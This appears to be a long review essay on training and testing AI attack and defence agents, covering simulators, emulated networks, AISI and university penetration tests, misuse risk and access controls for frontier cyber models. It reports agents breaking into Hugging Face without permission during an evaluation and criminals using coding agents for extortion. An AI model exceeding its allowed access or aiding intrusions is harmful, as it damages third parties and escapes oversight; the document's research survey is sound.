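The trained defender also had recurring faults. Against the bold attacker, it sometimes used up its decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when the intruder moved to a second machine. When it had not identified which attacker it faced, it sometimes alternated between disconnecting and restarting machines, which disrupted users for no benefit.

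### Measure on real software, learn in a simulator

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), short for Cyber Security Learning Environment, describes a way to use real software without training the defender directly on it. An attack or a defensive change on the platform's emulated networks can take minutes, compared with milliseconds in a simulator. Like CyGIL, the platform therefore fits a simulator to recordings from an emulated copy of the target network. The defender learns in the simulator, and the researchers then test it on the emulated network. If it does badly, they collect more data and repeat the process.

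Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, used this method on an emulated network of 31 devices. They counted security alerts over 23,000 intervals of 30 seconds, equivalent to eight days on one network. A training run took about 5 hours in the simulator, and testing the policies on the emulated network took another 12. The measurements are slow to collect, but several training runs can use the same measurements.

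The defender had seven responses, from cancelling users' credentials to blocking all outside traffic, and had to decide when to use each. The attacker also learned, choosing when to start an intrusion and when to stop it. As the attacker adapted, two fixed defensive rules did worse and the learned defender improved. The learned defender did almost as well on the emulated network as in the simulator.

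That agreement is much stronger evidence that the alert statistics are right than that blocking traffic would stop an intruder. Hammar and Stadler measured how many alerts occur with and without an intruder, but they assumed the probability that a response stops the intrusion. According to their description, this assumed probability also governs the state of the game in the emulated tests.

Hammar also derives a limit on how far a policy's expected reward in the simulator, $\tilde J$, can differ from its expected reward on the target network, $J$:

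$$|J-\tilde J|\le\frac{\alpha\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest total error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next, $\beta$ is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\beta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is only 0.01, the limit is 99, while the highest possible total discounted reward is 100, so the guarantee is almost useless.

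A defender can learn roughly the right actions even in a simulator that predicts its score poorly. Hammar deliberately gave the simulator wrong values for the chance that an intrusion begins. The predicted scores were noticeably wrong, but defenders trained in the simulator did nearly as well as before on the emulated network. This weakens the claim that omissions from a simulator always lead to learning the wrong actions, although Hammar varied just one number and did not leave out a whole effect, such as alerts that the defender itself causes.

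### Why practice stops short of production

All of these experiments used emulated networks, including the one that Du and Kiekintveld call "operational". Its users and attackers are scripts, and it has only eight machines, which is small for a company network. Du and Kiekintveld leave larger networks and real users to future work, and warn that three days of training may not be enough in production. They also tested the defender only against the two attackers it had trained with, so part of its success may come from learning their scripts. Hammar and Stadler's attacker is more adaptable, but it controls only the timing and picks its actions during an intrusion at random from a fixed list.

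Replacing the scripts with a real company would solve some of these problems, but training could disrupt the company's work, which is a worse problem. On Du and Kiekintveld's network, a defender that chooses at random among five equally likely kinds of action disconnects a machine about 20 times and restarts one about 20 times in a single eight-minute attempt. An untrained policy may behave little better, and it needs hundreds of attempts to improve. Genuine intrusions are too rare to practise on, so the company would also have to attack itself repeatedly, which Wolk and colleagues warn could seriously disrupt its operations. Hammar never tried the learned policies in production, for safety and operational reasons.

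A company might let a learner explore some actions on its real network. For example, Du and Kiekintveld's defender can ask a machine to keep more detailed logs without disrupting users. The learner would still have to learn about disconnections and restarts elsewhere.

### What production logs can replace

Most organisations already keep logs of their real networks, and using them carries none of these risks. Logs can replace live practice wherever the agent's actions don't affect what happens. FOE-Dreamer's $u_t$, which predicts user activity without reference to the defender, and CSLE's measurement of alerts when no intruder is present are obvious candidates. For both, a year of records from real employees would probably be better than a script. Logs can also help with responses that staff use often, if the logs record what prompted each one.

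Logs cannot show the effect of an action that nobody took. If staff have never disconnected Vault during working hours, no log of their behaviour, however large, will show which programs would stop working.

Even common actions can mislead if the log omits the reasons for them, as in Zhang's example. Suppose Share raises 1,000 alerts in a year, 100 of them caused by intruders. Staff usually learn by telephone which alerts are genuine, and the log doesn't include the calls. Suppose also that disconnecting Share cuts an intruder's chance of stealing data from 80% to 30%:

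| Response | Genuine intrusions | False alarms | Thefts | Share of alerts followed by theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect Share | 90 | 10 | 27 | 27% |
| Leave it connected | 10 | 890 | 8 | 0.9% |

A learner trained only on the log would estimate that disconnecting Share makes theft thirty times as likely, when it actually prevents most thefts. Replaying the same intrusions on an emulated copy of the network, with and without the disconnection, would correct this error.

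## Whether skills learned in simulation carry over to real networks

An emulated copy of a network can expose a mistake that an agent learned from logs, and it can do the same for a mistake learned in a simulator. A researcher trains an agent in the simulator, lets it act on running software with no further training, and counts its successes. Two comparisons help to interpret that count:

$$\text{drop}=J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi),\qquad\text{gain}=J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi_0)$$

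The drop in an agent's success rate from the simulator to the real network measures how far the simulator overstated its ability. The gain on the real network over the same agent before simulator training measures how much the training helped. Both can be large at once. When Saika and colleagues moved a policy from one simulator to another, its success rate roughly halved, but it still did far better than random play. Conversely, a capable language model may break into a real machine without any simulator training, in which case its high success rate is not evidence that such training helps.

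### What would count as transfer

"Real" can mean several things. Suppose an attacker has learned in a simulator to get from Desk through Share to Vault. A researcher could make the test more realistic in four stages:

1. **Running software.** The three machines are the same, but a real login service answers the agent.
2. **An unfamiliar network.** The layout, the software or the number of machines differs from anything in training.
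3. **Users and opponents.** People or scripts do ordinary work on the machines, and somebody tries to stop the agent. For a defender, the opponent is the intruder.
4. **Production.** An organisation depends on the network, and nobody can reset it.

A test can be realistic in some ways but not others. A live network can have thousands of real users but nobody trying to stop the agent, so a success rate means little without a description of the test conditions.

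### Small attackers on running software

*NASimEmu* trained an attacking agent in simulation and then ran it once on ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. The agent broke into the first machine it found and used it to discover four more in two groups. It took over one of these, found nothing valuable, and moved on to the other group. By step 17 it had full control of a machine there and had recovered a sensitive file.

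The emulated network differed from the simulator in two ways. Connections were sometimes unreliable, and some attacks failed for no obvious reason. The agent got past both problems by repeating the failed action. It had no memory, and a failed action left its observation unchanged, so it usually chose the same action again without having learned to be persistent. Repeating an action helps when a server is busy, but not when it has locked the account.

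A single run shows that transfer is possible but not how often it happens. It is also unclear whether the network was new to the agent, because the main text describes a type of layout it had trained on, while the appendix names a larger type it had not. The agent's choices suggest that familiarity helped. It left the first group of machines after one setback, probably because groups in that position never held sensitive files in training. On a different layout, leaving that early could make it miss the target.

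*NASimEmu* provides the clearer evidence on unfamiliar layouts. In its simulator, it compared two neural networks that did about equally well on the layouts they trained on. One had a separate input position for each machine, and the other applied the same calculation to every machine. The second did better on layouts of a different size and shape, with about a sixteenth as many parameters.

The 66% success rate for CybORG comes from a larger test. Standen and colleagues trained 21 attackers in the simulator and ran each one ten times on a matching emulated network. The attackers succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs. The network had only three machines, including the attacker's own, and the shortest route to the goal took seven steps.

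Almost half of the attackers succeeded every time, and four never did. If "almost half" means ten, the other seven succeeded in 39 of their 70 runs. Somebody who trains one attacker this way is therefore more likely to get one that always works or never works than one that works at the average rate of two-thirds. Because runs of the same attacker often have the same outcome, the result is closer to a sample of 21 attackers than of 210 independent runs.

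The 34% failure rate doesn't cleanly measure the drop in performance outside the simulator either. Training ended once an attacker reached the goal within ten steps, and Standen and colleagues do not report how reliably the same attackers could repeat this in the simulator. Some may have stopped training after a lucky attempt, while others had learned the simulator's quirks, like the attacker that left out a routing step. The benefit of training is easier to judge, because an untrained policy choosing at random among eight kinds of action, each with its own settings, would rarely find the route.

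Other researchers cannot easily repeat the test. *NASimEmu* reports that CybORG's team never published the emulator and confirmed by email that they had stopped work on it.

Neither test had users or a defender, and neither clearly got past the first rung. The same is true of the test by Li and colleagues, whose attacker acted on the network that their simulator copied. Zhou and colleagues came closer to the second rung by altering the machines, but each of their tests involved only one machine.

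### Thirty-seven machines for two hours

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* describes a much harder test for defenders, set by researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. They built a network of 37 virtual machines on a cyber range belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Scripts played the part of employees, exchanging emails, opening files and logging in to other machines, while an automated tool attacked the network for two hours. Every earlier test on running software that the researchers found used fewer than ten machines.

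The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds. It could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, but it could not undo either action. At each check, it lost points for every machine the attacker controlled, according to how much that machine's secrecy and accuracy mattered. It also lost up to 5 points for each machine it had shut down, depending on how much people needed the machine, and half as much for each one it had cut off. Shutting down an ordinary office computer at the start would therefore lose the defender 5 points at each of about 240 checks, or about 1,200 points in all.

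The researchers trained two defenders by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using 2 million steps on varied models of the network. For one of them, the simulator raised a false alarm 1% of the time for each kind of attack step and missed 1% of real steps. A third defender followed a hand-written rule that responded to every alert, and a fourth did nothing. The researchers ran 134 attempts with these four and also gave the task to five people experienced in reading security logs.

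One version of the attacker headed almost straight for the payroll server, and the other explored more widely. The table gives the average costs with scripted employees present:

| Defender | Direct attacker: total cost | Of which disruption | Exploring attacker: total cost | Of which disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |
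| Trained with false alarms | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| Hand-written rule | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
| Trained without false alarms | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |

The defender trained with false alarms beat the hand-written rule against both attackers, so some of what it learned in the simulator carried over. Against the direct attacker, however, its combined penalty for damage and disruption was twice that of doing nothing. It prevented some damage, but damage would have had to count about 3.4 times as much relative to disruption to justify its interventions. The human participants also did slightly worse than doing nothing, though with only three of them the difference means little.

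Against the exploring attacker, the same defender's penalty was 21% lower than the penalty for doing nothing. That difference alone could be luck, since each defender had only about 30 attempts spread over four conditions and this one's results varied widely. But it also did better than doing nothing when no employees were present, with 7,779 penalty points against 11,020. The two people who faced this attacker reduced the penalty by 74%. Their disruption added about as many points as shutting down one office computer for most of the two hours, while the defender trained without false alarms caused as much disruption as shutting down ten for the whole time.

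The comparison between the two trained defenders shows that the simulator's most important omission was false alarms. The defender trained without them did worse than the hand-written rule in every condition. Adding false alarms to the simulator at a rate of just 1% turned the worst defender into the best automated one. On the emulated network, the false-alarm rate for each kind of attack step was higher, at 1.7% per check without employees and 3.3% with them. Training with 3% might have helped further, but the researchers did not test this.

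Part of the people's advantage may have come from having more information rather than more skill. They could read the security logs on a dashboard, while the trained defenders saw only alerts that a program had sorted into a few categories of attack step. If a log entry clearly showed that an alert came from an administrator's routine work, only the people could use that detail. More practice in the same simulator would not help the trained defenders with this, because the simulator would still leave that detail out of what they see.

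Several problems appeared only on running machines. The command for cutting off a machine at first also blocked its security alerts, so the defender couldn't see what happened there. Scripted employees switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. In some early rounds the attack tool barely worked, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until they noticed that doing nothing was just as effective. They fixed these faults before the final test but conclude that the method is still far from practical for a real organisation.

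### Language models on AISI's test networks

AISI has tested language models on a series of emulated networks built by experts. The first, The Last Ones, is a company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the result does not show how well it would have handled the industrial equipment.

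In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed both networks. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI figures in the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

According to the institute's April report, these networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

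The December test on the Zero Energy network removed part of that doubt. The network has stronger security controls, and AISI planted no route through it, so the models had to find an unintended one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

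Three conditions limit what follows for a real company, and they matter for different reasons:

- AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This makes the test a better measure of what the models can do, but a worse guide to what the public versions will do when someone asks.
- A setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Repeated runs cannot show how much this helped, because a head start can make every run easier.
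- No security team was watching. In the KTH test, people with only two crude commands reduced the damage from an exploring attacker from 10,875 points to 1,806. That attacker was a far simpler program, so the same defence might not stop GPT-6.2 Astra, but the absence of defenders is clearly not a minor detail.

Even so, the result belongs on the second rung, and it was achieved on a hardened network with no human help. It does not show that such models can break into any system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes 226 challenges on real systems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra therefore failed more than 60% of these challenges, although it completed every uninterrupted run on Zero Energy.

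### Finding every weakness

On AISI's networks, an attacker needs only one route to the goal, but a penetration tester's client wants to know about every weakness. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) measured how many weaknesses agents find. It tested them on three open-source applications with known security flaws, not on a live network, despite its title. Each application was freshly installed in a container, without users or defenders. Security researchers had listed 108 weaknesses across the three.

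Conde and colleagues tested three agent systems, two of them with four language models each, and ran every combination three times on each application. No combination found all the weaknesses in one run. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, did best overall, ahead of two systems designed for penetration testing. About 81% of what it reported was correct, so a large client could still have many false reports to check.

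Combining repeated runs helped some agents and harmed others. One system nearly doubled the share of weaknesses it found when the researchers combined three independent runs, with few added errors. Another system using the same model accumulated so many false reports that its combined score on one application was lower than its average for a single run. A test that only checked whether an agent found one hidden string would not have shown these differences. The researchers listed 20 weaknesses in one of the three applications, which came from a set of capture-the-flag tasks.

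### A live university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested agents with permission on the live computer science networks of a large university, which had about 8,000 machines and real users. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses, starting with an ordinary student's access. The researchers counted about ten hours of work for each professional and the first ten hours of their own agent, ARTEMIS.

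ARTEMIS is software built around existing language models. One model supervises and divides the work among others, and a separate component checks each finding before submitting it. Lin and colleagues tried two versions with different models. The better one submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and came second overall with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. Weaknesses earned more points if they were serious or technically difficult. By the number of valid findings alone, ARTEMIS would have come third, because two professionals had 13 each.

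ARTEMIS's mistakes reflected how it observed the network. After some failed logins, a server sent it back to the login page with a normal response code, and it reported that the logins had worked. A person looking at the screen would have noticed the failure at once. ARTEMIS also missed a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an older server that the professionals abandoned because their browsers refused to open the server's page.

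When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising promising leads rather than carrying out the attack. A short exercise with one target is a poor test of the ability to recognise leads, because it has already narrowed the search.

Similar benchmark scores do not guarantee similar results on a real network. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench capture-the-flag tasks when run in ARTEMIS and 45.9% when run in CyAgent, a simpler program. On the university's live network, it scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, beating five of the ten professionals, but only 19.4 in CyAgent, beating none. Each combination had only one live trial, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

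The network had real users, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. An agent can therefore face less opposition on a production network than on an emulated network with an active defender. A researcher also watched every agent and could stop it. The test lasted ten hours, while most professional tests last one to two weeks.

Agents have also reached production systems without permission. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. This incident proves that such an attack is possible, but it can't be used to estimate a success rate because nobody counted comparable attempts that failed.

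### Did simulated practice make the difference?

It is easy to run two claims together. One is that capable general models can attack real software, and the results from AISI, Irregular and Lin and colleagues support it strongly. The other is that training on simulated attack paths gave agents this ability. The tests that reached the highest rungs are of little help with that claim:

| Test | Network | What it lacked | Trained in a simulator? |
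|---|---|---|---|
| *NASimEmu* | 10 virtual machines | Users, a defender, repeated runs | Yes |
| Standen and colleagues | 3 virtual machines | Users, a defender, an unfamiliar layout | Yes |
| The KTH test | 37 virtual machines | Real users, a human attacker | Yes |
| Conde and colleagues | 3 vulnerable applications | Users, a defender | Not known |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hardened test network | An active defender | Not known |
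| Lin and colleagues | About 8,000 machines in production | Defenders free to intervene | Not known |

The general models are marked "not known" because these tests compared finished products. GPT-6 Astra may differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in its size, data, general reasoning and amount of security practice, and AISI's results cannot separate the effects of these differences. The Decoder reported after the May tests that AISI sees the gains as a by-product of broader improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. That is plausible, but a developer could also have trained on simulated attacks without saying so.

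Lin and colleagues did not train the models in ARTEMIS, yet changing the software around GPT-5 nearly tripled its live score. Researchers who change both the software and the training could easily credit the wrong one for an improvement.

The second claim is better supported for small policies. These start with no knowledge, so the attackers in *NASimEmu* and CybORG must have learned in the simulator which action to choose next. This is a narrower skill than breaking into a network, because people had already written the code that carried out each action, and *NASimEmu*'s emulator also worked out automatically how to reach a machine through others that the agent controlled. The skill that carried over was putting prepared actions in a useful order. The KTH defenders likewise learned when to use two prepared commands, and the result depended heavily on whether the simulator had included false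 alarms.

Among studies of language models, *Cyber-Zero* comes closest to isolating the effect of simulated practice, because its model improved after training only on simulated sessions. But those sessions drew on write-ups of real solutions, and the tests were standalone exercises, not attacks across a network. PrivEsc-LLM practised on running machines, so it didn't have to transfer skills from a simulator to real software, but it still usually failed on the family of weaknesses that its developers had withheld from training.

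A convincing test of the second claim for language models would compare a model with a copy trained on complete simulated attack paths, running both with the same software on an emulated network that neither had seen. A third version, given the same amount of training on unrelated computing tasks, would show whether any practice with tools helps as much as the attack paths do. The network would need users and an active defender, because most existing tests leave out false alarms and opposition.

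Such a test would also need nearly 100 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 60%. If every attempt took as long and cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, testing both versions would take about 1,000 hours of network time and cost about $10,000. A laboratory could manage that, especially if it ran several copies of the network at once, but it would require far more attempts than the single run in *NASimEmu* or the ten per model on The Last Ones.

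## Misuse: what attack-trained models add to what is already available

GPT-6 Astra is a far stronger attacker than PrivEsc-LLM, but people use it through OpenAI, which can monitor their work, refuse requests or close their accounts. PrivEsc-LLM takes over single machines with familiar weaknesses, and it runs on its user's own hardware without a company overseeing its use. Whether training such models makes the world more dangerous depends on their marginal risk, the harm people could do with them beyond what they could already do without them.

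### Two views of a small attacker

People who think specialised training matters point to its low cost. For about $121 in computing time, Normann and colleagues turned a small model that failed most of the time into one that nearly always succeeds. Once a copy is on a private computer, no provider can monitor it, make it refuse a request or withdraw it. Normann and colleagues write that the risk of misuse is real.

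People who think attack-trained models add little reply that criminals have better options. They argue that general models outperform specialized ones, that general models' skill came largely from progress in coding and reasoning, and that models anyone can download are only months behind. The security newsletter Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* applies this argument to attempts to keep strong models away from attackers. It interprets a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer expect such attempts to work.

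Defenders also want small models because details of a company's weaknesses can stay on its own hardware. Rigaki and colleagues built *Hackphyr* for the same reason. Normann and colleagues warn that a cloud provider may log and keep such data. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, also raise national sovereignty as a concern.

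### Where general models got their skill

Holding back attack recordings cannot keep models from learning to attack if that skill comes with skill at coding. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) supports that premise, describing Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the skills go together because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws.

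This is a developer's explanation, not an experimental result. To test it, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of the model without any security material and compare the two. A general model's early training includes a great deal of text about security, and some coding exercises overlap with security work, so the model learns something about attacks even if nobody set out to teach it. The account is good evidence that a model can become a strong attacker without dedicated attack training, but it doesn't show how much such training would add.

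OpenAI has twice trained models specifically for security tasks. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained a copy of its open model gpt-oss on capture-the-flag tasks, but it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold for cyber risk. In November 2026 the company launched a specialised product, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* calls a major leap in security research. OpenAI trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws, and also to stay within the limits a researcher sets. OpenAI already had one of the strongest general models, so it evidently thought specialisation was worth paying for. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice at attacking, because the training was also meant to make the model obey limits.

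### How far a small specialist trails

On the privilege-escalation benchmark, PrivEsc-LLM looks close to the best general model:

| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivEsc-LLM | 93.3% | $0.002 | One consumer graphics card |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | $0.012 | One consumer graphics card |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% | $0.005 | A server |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.176 | Anthropic's service |

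The benchmark understates the gap, because Claude Opus 4.7 had no room to score higher. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on much harder tests. One uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model using the same software did so in any. On a second test, with 898 repaired flaws in widely used programs, Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw 157 times and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. PrivEsc-LLM has not taken either test, but it struggled with a documented family of weaknesses that it had not practised, so there is little reason to expect it to do well on them.

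The table also weakens the argument from price. DeepSeek V4 Flash, PrivEsc-LLM's teacher, does better than its student without any extra attack training from the researchers. PrivEsc-LLM's savings over Claude Opus 4.7 cover its training cost after about 700 successful takeovers. Its savings over DeepSeek V4 Flash are about a quarter of a cent per successful takeover, so covering the same cost takes about 47,000.

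The main benefit of specialised training is a smaller model. DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes and PrivEsc-LLM about 8, so PrivEsc-LLM suits someone who has a gaming computer and doesn't want to rent a server. But Gemma 4 31B also runs on such a computer, and it succeeds four times in five without specialised training.

Small general models are improving too. Probst and colleagues cite earlier work in which small open models succeeded on only 8 to 16% of standard privilege-escalation tasks. PrivEsc-LLM succeeded on 41% before its attack training, though the test conditions may have differed. Probst and colleagues also studied how to improve small models by changing only the software around them, and found that the models mainly struggled to find weaknesses rather than to exploit them. An attacker who never trains a model can therefore expect better small models, and better software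 for running them, over time.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

How long the wait would be depends on how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the best open model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for two slightly older open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests and models, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not mean that the gap has started to widen again.

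A lag of months can mean a large difference in ability when progress is as fast as it was on AISI's test networks between April and December. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models.

In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Epoch AI's estimate fits the early end of that range. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, which includes April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

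Open-weight models also often don't refuse, which is the other condition in the argument about private use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received. So someone who wants a capable, unmonitored model that doesn't refuse can get one without any attack training. The Decoder adds that open-weight models are much cheaper to run than closed ones, and that AISI expects defenders to have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

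Sceptics doubt that even the strongest models are as dangerous as their developers suggest. In June, Epoch AI described their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the worst fears, but it is weaker evidence about open models, because OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own servers and can cut off a user who attacks people with it.

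Because the lag is short, a general model overtakes a specialised one within a few months, which makes any single release less important. But somebody could also apply the same attack training to each new open model, and perhaps shorten the lag. Wallace and colleagues came closest to testing this. They found no large jump in capability, but their experiment is more than a year old and used a model much weaker than GLM-5.3.

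### Who gains from cheap competence

Low running costs by themselves probably help defenders more than criminals. A criminal who takes over 1,000 machines with PrivEsc-LLM instead of Claude Opus 4.7 saves about $174, which is trivial compared with the proceeds of extortion. At the same prices, a company that checks 10,000 machines every week would pay about $1,100 a year instead of about $91,000. The real bill would be higher with either model, because these prices are per successful takeover, and on a secure machine the agent would keep trying until it ran out of rounds.

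So far, the privilege-escalation benchmark has measured what an attacker needs from an agent better than what a defender needs. Every machine in it had a weakness, so Normann and colleagues could not measure false reports or whether the agent gives up when it should. An attacker who meets a secure machine can move on to another, but a company needs to know whether its machine is secure. A high success rate on vulnerable machines doesn't show that an agent can recognize a secure one.

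General models have already helped defenders a great deal. Normann and colleagues cite Mozilla, which fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, most of them found by AI agents. But a fix protects people only once they install it, and anyone can study it as soon as it is public. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find more flaws therefore also need to deliver fixes faster. Maintainers with few staff may struggle to do so, which seems a more serious problem than a cheap model for privilege escalation.

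The best-known cases of misuse involve a general model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Neither attacker needed a model trained for attacks. But both cases came to light because Anthropic could examine the accounts involved. An attacker using a private model leaves no such record, so the shortage of cases involving specialised models is weak evidence that nobody uses them.

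### Recordings or weights

A developer who has trained an attack model can publish its weights, the recordings it learned from, or both. The weights are the more immediate danger because the model can already carry out attacks, but they are tied to one underlying model, which will soon be out of date.

Recordings add no capability until someone trains a model on them, but they can also be used to train future models. The *Cyber-Zero* trajectories improved all eight models that Zhuo and colleagues tried. SFT supplied most of PrivEsc-LLM's improvement and took about an eighth of its computing time, so someone who already had the recordings could repeat it for roughly $15. Publishing the recordings but withholding the weights would therefore delay a competent engineer only briefly, though it would do more to stop people without that skill.

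The case for publishing recordings is that other researchers can check them for leaked answers or false successes, as Milner and colleagues did with capture-the-flag runs, and defenders can test whether their alarms would have detected the attack. Nobody can inspect a file of weights in this way. Recordings made on generated machines reveal nothing about any real organisation, but those made on a company's own network would include its layout and possibly its passwords.

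Normann and colleagues published their code, settings, datasets, models and test records. They argue that their model uses only documented weaknesses, that all experiments ran in isolation, and that publication lets others verify the results and do defensive research. Probst and colleagues, who trained no model, released their code and data. The two papers come from the same university and share two authors, so they don't show what the field as a whole releases.

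The argument about documented weaknesses is only partly convincing. Attackers learn no new techniques from the model, but Normann and colleagues say their contribution makes a model apply known techniques more reliably, and unskilled attackers lack that reliability. A better defence of publication is that DeepSeek V4 Flash was already available and more reliable. This defence holds for PrivEsc-LLM but would fail for an attack-trained version of the strongest open model. OpenAI released the original gpt-oss but not its own attack-trained copy.

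### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June 2026 it split the next version into two products, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos, which has some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders. Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards cautious and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the current versions keep this arrangement, but more organisations can now apply for Mythos.

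Since October, applicants have had to choose among three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and developing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users |
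| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users, with the US government involved in the review |

Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every level. It normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data in storage they control. The usual requirement still conflicts with the defenders' wish to keep sensitive data on their own systems. Independent penetration testers cannot apply for the Red Team level. For both groups, a small local model is a real alternative, even if it is much weaker.

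OpenAI bases its restrictions on a model's cyber risk rating, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, a programme for defenders.

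Both companies thus restrict access by who the user is and what the work is for. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out a drawback, that two AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. The restrictions also keep an ability scarce only until open models match it. If that takes about half a year, defenders have that long to find and repair flaws first, which is worthwhile only if they use the time.

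### What the law reaches

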